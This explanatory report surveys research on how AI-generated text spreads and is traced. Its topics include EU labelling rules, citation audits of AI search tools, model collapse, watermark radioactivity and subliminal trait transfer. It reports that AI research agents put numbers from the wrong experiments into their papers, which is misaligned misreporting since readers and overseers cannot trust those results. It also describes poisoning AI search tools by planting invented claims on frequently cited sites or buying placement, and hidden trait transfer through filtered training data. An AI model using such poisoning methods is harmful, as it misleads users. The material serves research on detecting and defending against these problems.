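If the drug example took place in the EU after the new rules took effect, the first assistant's provider would have to mark the summary of the trial report, because summarizing goes beyond standard editing. Under the Code, a 300-token summary would need a watermark, but a reply of only "the drug works in adults" would be too short to need one.

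The clinic's duty would depend on who asked for the summary. If an employee did so at work, the clinic would be a deployer, and its patient page would inform the public about health. The page would need a label unless someone with relevant knowledge had checked the facts and the clinic had taken editorial responsibility. Nobody at the clinic opened the trial report, so it would be hard to argue that the facts had been checked.

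But the clinic might have copied a summary that someone else had generated. It would then have had no authority over how the AI system was used, and the European Commission doesn't regard such an organization as a deployer, so Article 50 wouldn't require the clinic to label the page. The person who generated the summary might not have to label it either, if they made it for personal use or never published it. Copied text can therefore be published without anyone being required to label it.

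The same distinction applies to the journalist. If the journalist generated the summary at work, the newspaper is the deployer and must either label the text or meet the conditions for reviewed text. The Code lets news organizations rely on their existing editorial procedures and doesn't require other publishers to document each review. A reader who saw no label couldn't find out whether anyone had compared the sentence about adults with the trial report.

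When the 63-year-old patient asks about the drug, the second assistant's provider has to mark the answer and make sure the patient knows it comes from an AI system. The answer doesn't count as published text, since only the patient can see it. Article 50 doesn't require the assistant to test the clinic page and the article for watermarks, or to mention that both repeat one AI summary, which is what the patient most needs to know about them.

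### Rules that come closer to recording sources

The example supports the claim that these laws cover the origin of content but not the sources an answer relied on. So does the European Commission's statement that providers don't have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. A few rules come closer to covering those sources, but none would connect the patient's answer to the trial.

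Under the Code, providers must try to preserve existing metadata marks when their AI system turns a user's file into something new. An image generated with one company's tool and altered with another's could therefore keep the first company's mark. The Code also encourages, but does not require, providers to record what their system changed and to describe the content's origin across several steps of work. Neither measure helps with plain text.

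The Commission's guidance on AI agents is the only one of these provisions to mention reliance on other AI output. Under the guidance, an agent should identify itself as an AI system to the person instructing it at important moments, including when it relies on another AI system's output. This could remind the user to be careful, but the guidance doesn't require the agent to name the output or say what that output was based on.

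The conditions for reviewed text do concern sources, because the Commission's definition of editorial control includes making sure that sources are trustworthy. An editor who did this for the clinic page would probably have opened the trial report, found the age limit and prevented the error. But this check depends on the editor's work and leaves no record that a later reader could follow.

A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary covers the model as a whole, so a reader who learns from it that a model was trained on medical journals still can't tell which study, if any, led to a particular sentence.

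Privacy rules also limit how much a provider can record. The Code allows logs only of a system's output, and providers must delete them once they have served their purpose. These limits protect people who paste medical records or private letters into a chatbot. A log kept under the Code could therefore contain the first assistant's summary, but not the trial report the user had supplied.

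## How far does machine-made content travel, and how is that measured?

The marking rules cover little of what happens to a text after publication, and only providers can search their own logs, so most evidence about reuse comes from outsiders. They inspect the pages that AI tools cite, track a source they already know is machine-made, or publish an invented claim and wait for it to reappear. A few compare research papers with the files behind them.

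### Testing the pages that AI tools cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos estimate that about 16% of the sources cited by AI search tools are AI-generated. They collected 712 questions about politics, health and the environment that people had put to AI systems, and used a program to enter them into the public versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could download the text of 19,154 of these, and the detector Pangram classed 3,056 as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

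The 7,112 missing pages, which included PDFs, videos and pages that no longer existed, leave a wide range of possible results. The AI-generated share of all cited pages would be 11.6% if none of the missing pages were AI-generated and 38.7% if all of them were. The missing pages also affect the figures for single tools. ChatGPT's 7.3% is 765 flagged pages out of all 10,453 that it cited, including the untested ones. If 73% of its pages downloaded successfully, as in the whole sample, Pangram flagged about 10% of the ones it tested.

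Detector errors probably make the overall figure too low. In a preliminary test, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it also missed 31% of the AI-written pages among those cited, about 23% of the tested pages would be AI-written. This correction is rough, because nobody confirmed that a machine wrote all 105 articles. The human texts all dated from before 2022, so they don't show how often Pangram wrongly flags text that people write today.

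The definition of "AI-generated" matters even more. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* counted pages that were at least AI-assisted, and found that they made up 87.8% of the pages cited in Google's AI summaries. An article that a person wrote with some help from AI can count towards that figure but not towards the 16%.

The flagged pages in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos were also spread across 1,754 websites, two thirds of which had only one such page. The 35 websites with the most flagged pages accounted for about a quarter of the total, and these included Reddit and the US government's archive of medical papers. Blocking those 35 would therefore leave about three quarters of the flagged pages in place and remove many useful sources.

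### Does Google's summary tool favor AI-written pages?

Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, studied Google's AI Overviews on questions about subjects such as health and money. They found that AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written pages at the same rank in the search results. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved search results.

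Originality.ai, which sells an AI-text detector, ran a similar study of 29,000 questions with its own detector. In *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, it reports that it could not classify another 15.2% of the citations. Of the citations to pages outside Google's top 100 results, 12.8% were AI-generated, compared with 7.7% of citations to pages in the top 100. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but Kakimov and colleagues found a gap in the same direction.

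Neither study shows that Google's system prefers machine writing as such. Chen and Koudas (2026) found in *What Drives AI Citations?* that pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched users' questions received more citations than other pages on the same website. Publishers can use AI to produce pages that answer popular questions in almost the same words, which might be enough to explain the difference.

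A high share of AI-written sources also doesn't mean the answers are wrong. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%. The cited websites scored higher on the paper's measure of credibility than those on the first page of ordinary search results. Comparing claims with cited pages would not catch the clinic's missing age limit, because the second assistant's answer agrees with the clinic page.

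Citation audits start with the answers AI tools give and trace the sources cited. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network of publishers trying to influence AI answers, points out that these audits don't start with whoever produced the cited content. An audit can therefore estimate how much of what AI tools cite is machine-made, but not how much published machine-made content no tool cited.

### Counting links to Grokipedia

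xAI's chatbot Grok generates and edits Grokipedia's articles, so researchers can track their spread by counting links to the site, without a detector. In early 2026, The Verge gathered counts from several analytics companies, which Storyboard18 relayed. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers, from a set of 13.6 million prompts. English Wikipedia had about 2.9 million citations in the same set. Ahrefs also found Grokipedia in about 8,600 answers from Gemini, 7,700 from Copilot, 567 from AI Overviews and two from Perplexity. These counts can be compared as rates only if Ahrefs collected a similar number of answers from each tool.

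Another company, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's citations each day. The Ahrefs figure, which works out at 1.9% of answers, looks much higher, partly because an answer usually has several citations. With about 15 per answer, the average that Allaham and Diakopoulos found for ChatGPT, the Ahrefs figure would be roughly 0.13% of citations. This is still at least six times Profound's estimate, perhaps because the two companies track different prompts.

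Disagreements of this size are common in web analytics. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, compared two commercial platforms' estimates of visits to the same new pages on a telecommunications website and found that they differed by a factor of 7.5 to 27. But when Pagadala compared twelve sections of the website in pairs, the platforms agreed on which section had more visits in 60 of 66 cases. The study covered web traffic, not AI citations, but it is a reason to trust such companies' rankings of sources more than their exact totals.

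The same caution applies to changes over time. The later count that Klonick and DiResta cited in August was roughly 356,000 citations across several AI systems, whereas the 263,000 figure counts ChatGPT answers, so the difference between them does not measure growth. The trends within each company's own data are better evidence that the use of Grokipedia was increasing. Profound reported a steady rise since mid-November 2025, and Semrush saw similar growth in Google's AI products from December.

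A link to Grokipedia also doesn't prove that AI shaped the particular claim. When the site launched, many of its entries were copies or close adaptations of Wikipedia articles, so some links lead to sentences that people wrote. Counting links to Grokipedia also misses indirect influence, such as when a blogger repeats a mistake from Grokipedia and ChatGPT cites the blog.

### Planting an invented claim

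When a researcher publishes an invented claim, later appearances of its details almost certainly come from that publication. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten AI search tools, four mainly for the English-language web and six mainly for the Chinese-language web.

1. In March 2026, they asked each tool 120 questions and recorded which websites it cited. Ordinary users could post on six to ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites.
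2. For each tool, they chose its most-cited site on which they could publish. Some tools shared a favorite, which left nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and Sohu.
3. They checked that the tools had no information about their invented topics and didn't already use the details they planned to plant.
4. In April, they posted one article about each of three topics on each site, 27 in total. The articles contained distinctive names, phrases and numbers.
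5. For seven days, they asked every tool five questions about each topic and recorded whether the answer linked to a post or repeated a planted detail.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* names the three topics: a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol," a real debate about whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, and a fictional keyboard. The table counts answers from the first day a tool cited a post about the topic.

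| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers that linked to a post | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |

These percentages exclude the tools that never cited a topic and, for the other tools, the days before they first cited it. Over the whole week, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) linked to a post.

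The debate about programmers already had plenty of coverage, which may have crowded out the new articles. The keyboard was as new to the web as the protocol, but a question about which keyboard to buy can bring up many real keyboards. Liu and colleagues don't settle on a single cause, because the topics differed in how much competition they faced and in the kinds of questions asked. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, nine produced at least one citation or planted detail.

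The planted details help distinguish citing a page from using it. Perplexity linked to a post about the protocol in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail. Grok linked to one in 30 of 32 answers and repeated a planted detail in 17. But an answer without a planted detail may have drawn on a post too, for example by using its general definition and leaving out the unusual numbers.

The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about obscure travel destinations, placing one on a site that AI tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited site appeared in AI answers before the other did. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts to appear in an answer, and a self-hosted WordPress blog with 40 posts did not appear within a week.

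Small websites aren't always ignored, however. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* describes a technology reporter who claimed in a blog post to be the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Leading AI tools repeated the claim within 24 hours. Few other pages had probably covered that question, so there was little to contradict him.

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote a fictional imaging technique, and the company published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, the Chinese tool Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its planted details. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

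Planting a claim gives much stronger evidence of cause than auditing citations, but the results are hard to generalize. A made-up protocol has no competing sources, and the researchers asked about it directly. The 63% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often AI tools repeat ordinary mistakes in well-covered subjects. The drug trial claim might resemble the protocol while the drug is new, and be more like the debate about programmers once many other pages discuss it.

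### From chatbots into published papers

The invented eye condition bixonimania spread further than any of these claims. Dagens' *Scientists invented fake disease—and AI told users it was real*, which summarizes a report in Nature, says the fake papers appeared in 2024 and chatbots were describing the condition within weeks. Some mentioned it even when the user hadn't asked about it, which a test using only direct questions would miss. The same system could treat bixonimania as real in one answer and fake in another, depending on how the question was worded, so a single question is a poor test of whether a claim has spread.

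A journal retracted a peer-reviewed paper that had cited the invented condition. The citation proves that the condition reached the scientific literature. Dagens suggests that the researchers got it from a chatbot, but the citation doesn't prove this, and they could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search.

False claims can spread in a similar way without anyone planting them. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for industry news and reading about a September 2025 Google update that never happened. Perplexity cited the blogs of two marketing agencies, which Ray identified as AI-generated. Ray suspects that one AI-written article invented the update and that automated sites then copied it from each other. This is plausible, but the first article has not been identified, so nobody can confirm the order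 of events. Ray noticed the error only because of specialist knowledge.

### Is it acceptable to plant falsehoods?

The experiments that produce the clearest evidence also add false information to the web. Bixonimania, an invented eye condition, was riskier than a fictional keyboard because people with real eye complaints might have taken it as a diagnosis. The jokes and disclaimers in the papers could warn anyone who read them, but chatbot users saw only the chatbot's answer.

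Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and content aimed at vulnerable people. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes similar precautions. The researchers dropped an invented medical regimen because it could have harmed someone who found it outside the study. They also dropped a claim that a fictional aircraft outperformed its competitors, since it could have appeared in searches about real aircraft.

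Removing the content afterwards is harder than choosing a safe topic. Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 articles after eleven days and kept asking questions until day 15, when Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the protocol. Cached copies or an outdated search index could explain this. The researchers had also paid for 13 posts, which they could only ask the platforms to remove.

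They defend the experiments by arguing that companies already sell such placements, so the measurements are more useful to people trying to prevent manipulation than to those who practice it. They also reported their findings to the operators of all ten tools, and six acknowledged them. This defense is reasonable for experiments with harmless topics but less convincing for medical ones, where the people at risk haven't agreed to take part.

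Under this restriction, nobody can directly measure how quickly a dangerous medical falsehood would spread. But researchers could study some of the same questions with new claims that are true. For example, they could count the benches in a little-known park, publish the number and see which AI tools repeat it. This would show how quickly the tools pick up a new claim and whether they credit its source, without misleading anyone.

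### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Some errors enter a text before anyone else can copy it. AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results, and the files they leave behind let others check each number against its source. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) did this for papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity.

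Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, and 158 came from the result the paper described. Of the remaining 53, which were unsupported, six were missing from the agent's files and 47 were there but belonged to something else. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this second kind.

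One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the agent's files this number was a standard deviation from a different test. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. Because of matches like these, searching the files for the number alone accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, so it is almost useless as a check.

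Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at the words around each number.

1. It finds every result in the agent's files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words near the number in the paper (C) with the words attached to the result in the file (E), and calculates a score:

```
score = (words in both C and E) / ( √(words in C or E) × √(words in C) )
```

3. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, called decoys.
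4. It certifies the original number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

Suppose the paper has six relevant words near the number, the file has four, and three appear in both. That makes seven different words in total, and the score is 3 / (√7 × √6), or about 0.46. The decoys guard against coincidence, because if a slightly wrong number scores as well as the correct one, the surrounding words don't identify the right result.

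Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a low score is a reason to look more closely rather than evidence of an error. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

On average, the checker certified 76% and 63% of the numbers in papers by two OpenAI agents, and 8–17% in papers by the seven other agents. These figures cover only 99 of the 135 papers, partly because some agents had left too much data to process.

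A citation audit wouldn't detect this kind of error, because someone who copied the 0.045 would repeat the number exactly and could cite the right paper for it. To find the mistake, a reader would need the agent's files, which most published papers don't include.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models also invent references. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that AI models are making up papers, journals and archives, such as the *Journal of International Relief*. Students and researchers then ask archivists for these documents.

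Such requests reveal only the false references that somebody tried to look up. An author who copies a reference without looking it up never contacts an archive. The warning therefore shows that the problem is large enough for archivists to notice, but not how often later authors repeat an invented reference.

An invented title should be fairly easy to search for, because no real document with that name will appear in the results. But if the title appears in two papers, the second author may have copied it from the first, or both may have got it independently from the same AI model. A count of repeated references would include both cases. Dates could rule out copying in one direction, and an unusual misspelling shared by both papers would make copying more likely. A check for missing documents wouldn't have caught bixonimania, because the preprints about it existed.

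### Sources without links and changes over time

Citation audits also miss pages a tool reads but doesn't cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* examined about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled models, including the now outdated GPT-4o. Perplexity's Sonar model visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four.

A model can also repeat something it learned in training. Chen and Koudas found no supporting page for 46% of the brand mentions in ChatGPT's answers to commercial questions. A model might mention a company because its training data included thousands of AI-written reviews of that company, but counting the links in its answers would not show this.

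Most audits also capture only one moment. Chen and Koudas asked three AI tools the same 651 questions about home internet service every day for 90 days and measured how far the pattern of citations among pages of the same website persisted from one fortnight to another. After two weeks, the earlier and later patterns shared 40% of their variation for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, they shared 14%, 29% and zero. An audit from the spring may therefore be a poor guide to which pages the same tools cite in the autumn.

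Chen and Koudas tracked pages, while Liu and colleagues tracked particular claims for 15 days. Neither method could follow a claim that had lost both its link and its distinctive details, as happened when the nurse rewrote the AI summary.

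## What happens when models read or train on machine-made text?

Allaham and Diakopoulos put the share of machine-made sources at about 16%, but that count doesn't measure how those sources affect the answers. To test the effect, researchers have added machine-made pages to a search system in known amounts and trained models on other models' output.

### Search results full of rewritten pages

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions with human-checked reference answers. For each question, they downloaded ten pages from Google's top results. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small model, write 20 more pages per question in the role of a search-optimization specialist. Each new page combined a random selection of the ten originals and included their distinctive keywords.

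Yu and colleagues added the new pages one at a time, until these made up two thirds of the available pages. After each addition, a ranking program picked ten pages and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them. The ranking program was either BM25, an older formula that scores pages by the words they share with the question, or a language model. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers.

| Machine-made share of available pages | Share of top ten (BM25) | Share of top ten (language model) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (language model) |
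|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

At the end, a top ten picked at random would have been about 67% machine-made. Most of the 80% therefore comes from the number of machine-made pages, and about 13 points come from the rankers placing those pages higher.

Accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy wouldn't have noticed that most of the sources were now synthetic. Accuracy probably held up because the new pages were good. GPT-5-mini rated 67% of them as correct, compared with 52% of the originals. Yu and colleagues still consider the system fragile because its sources had become less diverse. They inferred this from the share of synthetic sources and didn't measure diversity directly, but every new page did come from the same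 ten originals, so eight rewritten pages in the top ten might add no evidence beyond what the originals contained.

Marking the new pages would have exposed the change, which did not show up in the accuracy figures. But removing every marked page would also have removed many correct ones. A dependency record would have been more useful, because the system could have kept a well-written page and still counted its evidence only once.

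In a separate test of deliberately bad content, GPT-5-nano wrote an enticing page for each question without using the originals, then replaced some facts with plausible false ones. Only 38% of these pages were correct. With BM25, they took up 24% of the top ten results when they were half of the available pages, and 19% when they were two thirds. With the language-model ranker, they took up less than 0.1%. The answering model almost never cited them, but accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

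The false pages may have ranked lower because they matched the questions less well. Unlike the good synthetic pages, they weren't built from top-ranked pages and their keywords. Their lower ranking therefore doesn't establish that language models can spot falsehoods.

### Models that read their own articles

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved documents. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) tested what happens when some of those documents repeat the model's own earlier answers.

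1. The model receives a question and at least five pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it. It writes ten answers.
2. The same model expands one or more of these answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer.
3. The articles join or replace the original sources, and the model writes ten new answers.
4. The cycle repeats for up to 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

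Druck and Smith counted a comparison question, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are, as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same streamers, products or places. They counted a more open question, such as how to improve a personal brand, as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat.

| What happens in each round | Comparisons collapsed at the end | Open questions collapsed at the end |
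|---|---|---|
| New articles replace all the sources | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| One new article replaces one original source | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| One new article joins a pool that software searches | 77.2% | 75.4% |

Across all the experiments, which also covered GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. With GPT-5.2 Chat, 2–3% of the comparisons and 21–32% of the open questions had already collapsed at the start. Answers didn't collapse in a control without self-written articles.

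Collapse here means that the answers become alike, which doesn't necessarily make them wrong. Chance also played a large part in which items survived. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of streamers. In a run about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none by the tenth round.

Early in the tests that replaced one source at a time, the models cited 38.9% of the articles they had written themselves, compared with 9.4% of the other AI-generated pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Quality explains only part of this gap. Among sources that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for relevance, organization and directness, the models cited 38.2% of the self-written articles and 13.3% of the rest. Druck and Smith suspect that models favor their own output, but can't tell whether the writing style or the matching conclusions matter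 more.

A general AI-text detector is therefore a poor remedy, since it would remove many pages that don't have this effect. A watermark is better suited, because a provider could use it to recognize its own model's articles before giving them back to the model. It would have to catch nearly all of them, because 22.8% of the comparisons had already collapsed after just one source was replaced with an article the model had written.

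Druck and Smith point out that a writer could also ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then write the article by hand. Like the nurse's rewritten summary, the article would contain the model's answer but no watermark, and only a record that it depended on ChatGPT would show the connection.

In the simulations, somebody keeps publishing the model's answer to exactly the same question, and nobody publishes anything new. The results show that collapse is possible, but they don't show that it is happening in commercial products.

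### Model collapse and its critics

Machine-made text that a model retrieves affects one answer at a time, but text it trains on changes the model itself. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse" in models trained on earlier models' output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that they demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a small language model. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes their work, rare events in the original data vanished and the model's behavior narrowed.

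Druck and Smith explain the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then weights a new die to match the results. There is a 73% chance that at least one number never came up. If so, the new die can't produce that number, and neither can any later die weighted to match the new die's rolls. Similarly, a rare fact may be missing from the text that a model generates to train its successor. Models also add errors because they never fit their training data perfectly.

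Keeping the old data prevents the worst of this. If the new die were also based on 60 earlier rolls, in which each number came up ten times, a number missing from the latest ten rolls would still have a probability of 10/70, or about 14%.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, each model predicted unseen stories worse than the last. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. The extra volume explained only part of this difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when a purely synthetic collection grew at the same rate.

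A simplified theory with linear models gives a similar picture. In multiples of the first model's error, the error after n generations grows roughly as follows:

```
new data replace old:            n
synthetic only, but growing:     1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n
original kept, new data added:   1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²
```

After 100 generations, these sums are 100, 5.2 and 1.63, and the last never exceeds 1.65. Results with real models aren't always this good. In a test with image generators, keeping the old data only slowed the decline.

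GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the TinyStories dataset, so the "real" data in the language experiment were also synthetic. The result supports keeping a fixed starting collection, whether people or models wrote it. To do this, a developer needs dated copies of its training data more than a detector of machine-made text.

Part of the dispute about model collapse is over what the term means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions and argues that they sometimes conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as results much worse than the same amount of natural data would have given. Keeping the old data can stop error from growing but still leave results much worse than natural data would have given.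 *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which too much accumulated synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow.

Results from large-scale training are less alarming for some kinds of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no decline after one round of training on rephrased web text, alone or mixed with natural text, but model-written textbook-style material did produce patterns typical of collapse. This may be because rephrased text takes its content from an existing page, while a generated textbook draws more on what the model learned in training. A dependency record could distinguish the two kinds of text, whereas a mark would label both as machine-made.

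Marks could still help developers decide when to use each kind of data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a theoretical study, found that mixing real and synthetic data caused a strong form of collapse, while training in two stages avoided it. Developers need to know which data are synthetic to train in stages.

### A watermark can leave a trace in another model

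When one model's output carries a green-list watermark, a second model trained on that output can also learn to favor the green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that the first model's provider can detect this.

They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, with and without a watermark, and trained the older Llama-1-7B on various mixtures. When the provider can run the suspect model itself, the test works like this:

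1. The provider gives the suspect model watermarked text from its own model.
2. At each position, software records the token that the suspect considers most likely to come next.
3. The provider uses its secret key to check whether that token is green.
4. The software counts each combination of tokens only once and skips any that the suspect could have copied from the text in front of it.

Testing on the provider's own text matters because the green list changes with the preceding tokens. The suspect model can only have learned a preference for token combinations like those in its training data, so a test on unrelated text would detect little.

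The trace can be very faint. A quarter of the vocabulary was green in this experiment, so an untainted model should choose about 56,250 green tokens out of 225,000. If it chose roughly 57,130, or 25.4%, the usual formula would put the probability of getting that many by chance at 1 in 100,000.

Results also depended on what the provider knew. Each cell below gives a share of watermarked training text that the test detected and the probability of getting such a result by chance.

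| | Provider can run the suspect model | Provider sees only its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has the training texts | 1% (below 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (below 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Provider doesn't have them | 5% (below 10⁻⁵) | 10% (below 10⁻⁵) |

The test needs the counting rules in the last step. Without them, the test on answers alone wrongly gave a probability below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked text. With them, the evidence is unusually strong. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that the owner picks the key at random before releasing the text, which allows a sound calculation of how often the test would flag a model that had not trained on it.

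Watermarked text can also leave a trace before the final stage of training. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 10 billion tokens that included watermarked exam questions. When the leaked questions had raised a model's score on one exam by five points, the test detected the trace, with a 1 in 1,000 probability of such a result arising by chance. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that SynthID-Text, the method behind Gemini's and Claude's watermarks, also leaves a trace. That test required the training texts and access to the suspect model.

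A company investigating a competitor usually has neither. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a third model to compare texts. The method calculates which changes to this model's parameters would make each text more probable. It does this for the suspect's answers, for the provider's text under its real key, and for the provider's text under many unused keys. If the changes for the suspect's answers match those for the real key better than those for almost all the unused keys, the suspect probably trained on the provider's output.

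The new method was tested on 1,200 models trained on another model's mathematical reasoning, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, the new method detected 79% of the models and the 2024 test detected 29%. With three preceding tokens, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. Google's published experiments with SynthID-Text used four, so detection could be harder still. Further training on unmarked text also weakens the signal in a model's answers.

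Copying text isn't even necessary. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student model picked up a trace from an evaluator's numerical scores alone.

Unlike most dependency records, these traces don't require the second developer's cooperation. But they only connect a model to a provider and can't trace a particular claim to its source. If a new model wrote that "the drug works in adults," the test might show that the model had trained on the first assistant's output, but not that this sentence came from the assistant's summary.

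### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pass on traits that, unlike a watermark, nobody meant to put in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl.

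Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's parameters and appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it trains only a small add-on. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in one test. After training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a fully trained student named the cat in 3% of its answers, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on. But with far more data, the fully trained student acquired the trait too. LoRA therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary for it.

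Models pass on traits most easily to related models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared student models with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows the number of runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
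|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues also looked for what transmits the preference. They replaced each number in the training lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number. After this change, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models and 5–36% in the OLMo models.

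This is a serious problem for filtering by content. If part of the signal is how often ordinary numbers appear across thousands of lists, no single list contains anything to remove. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that preferences also passed through worked mathematics problems after the researchers had excluded every mention of the target. Filters can still catch open statements of a trait, and some apparently clean data contain readable hints, but passing the filter doesn't show that the data are free of the teacher's influence.

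Testing the student model after training can miss the trait too. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The share of replies that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. When the researchers removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. Two of the three teachers were chosen because their output passed the filter unusually well, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

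A watermark on the number lists could identify the teacher's provider but not the teacher's instructions. A dependency record could list the specific teacher model, its base model and its instructions. A developer could then avoid training a student on output from a closely related model with a known flaw. If someone discovered the flaw only later, the record would also identify every model descended from that teacher. It wouldn't show which of them had inherited the trait, so the right response would be to retest each one under more than one set of instructions, much as with Tether's "unsettled" verdict.

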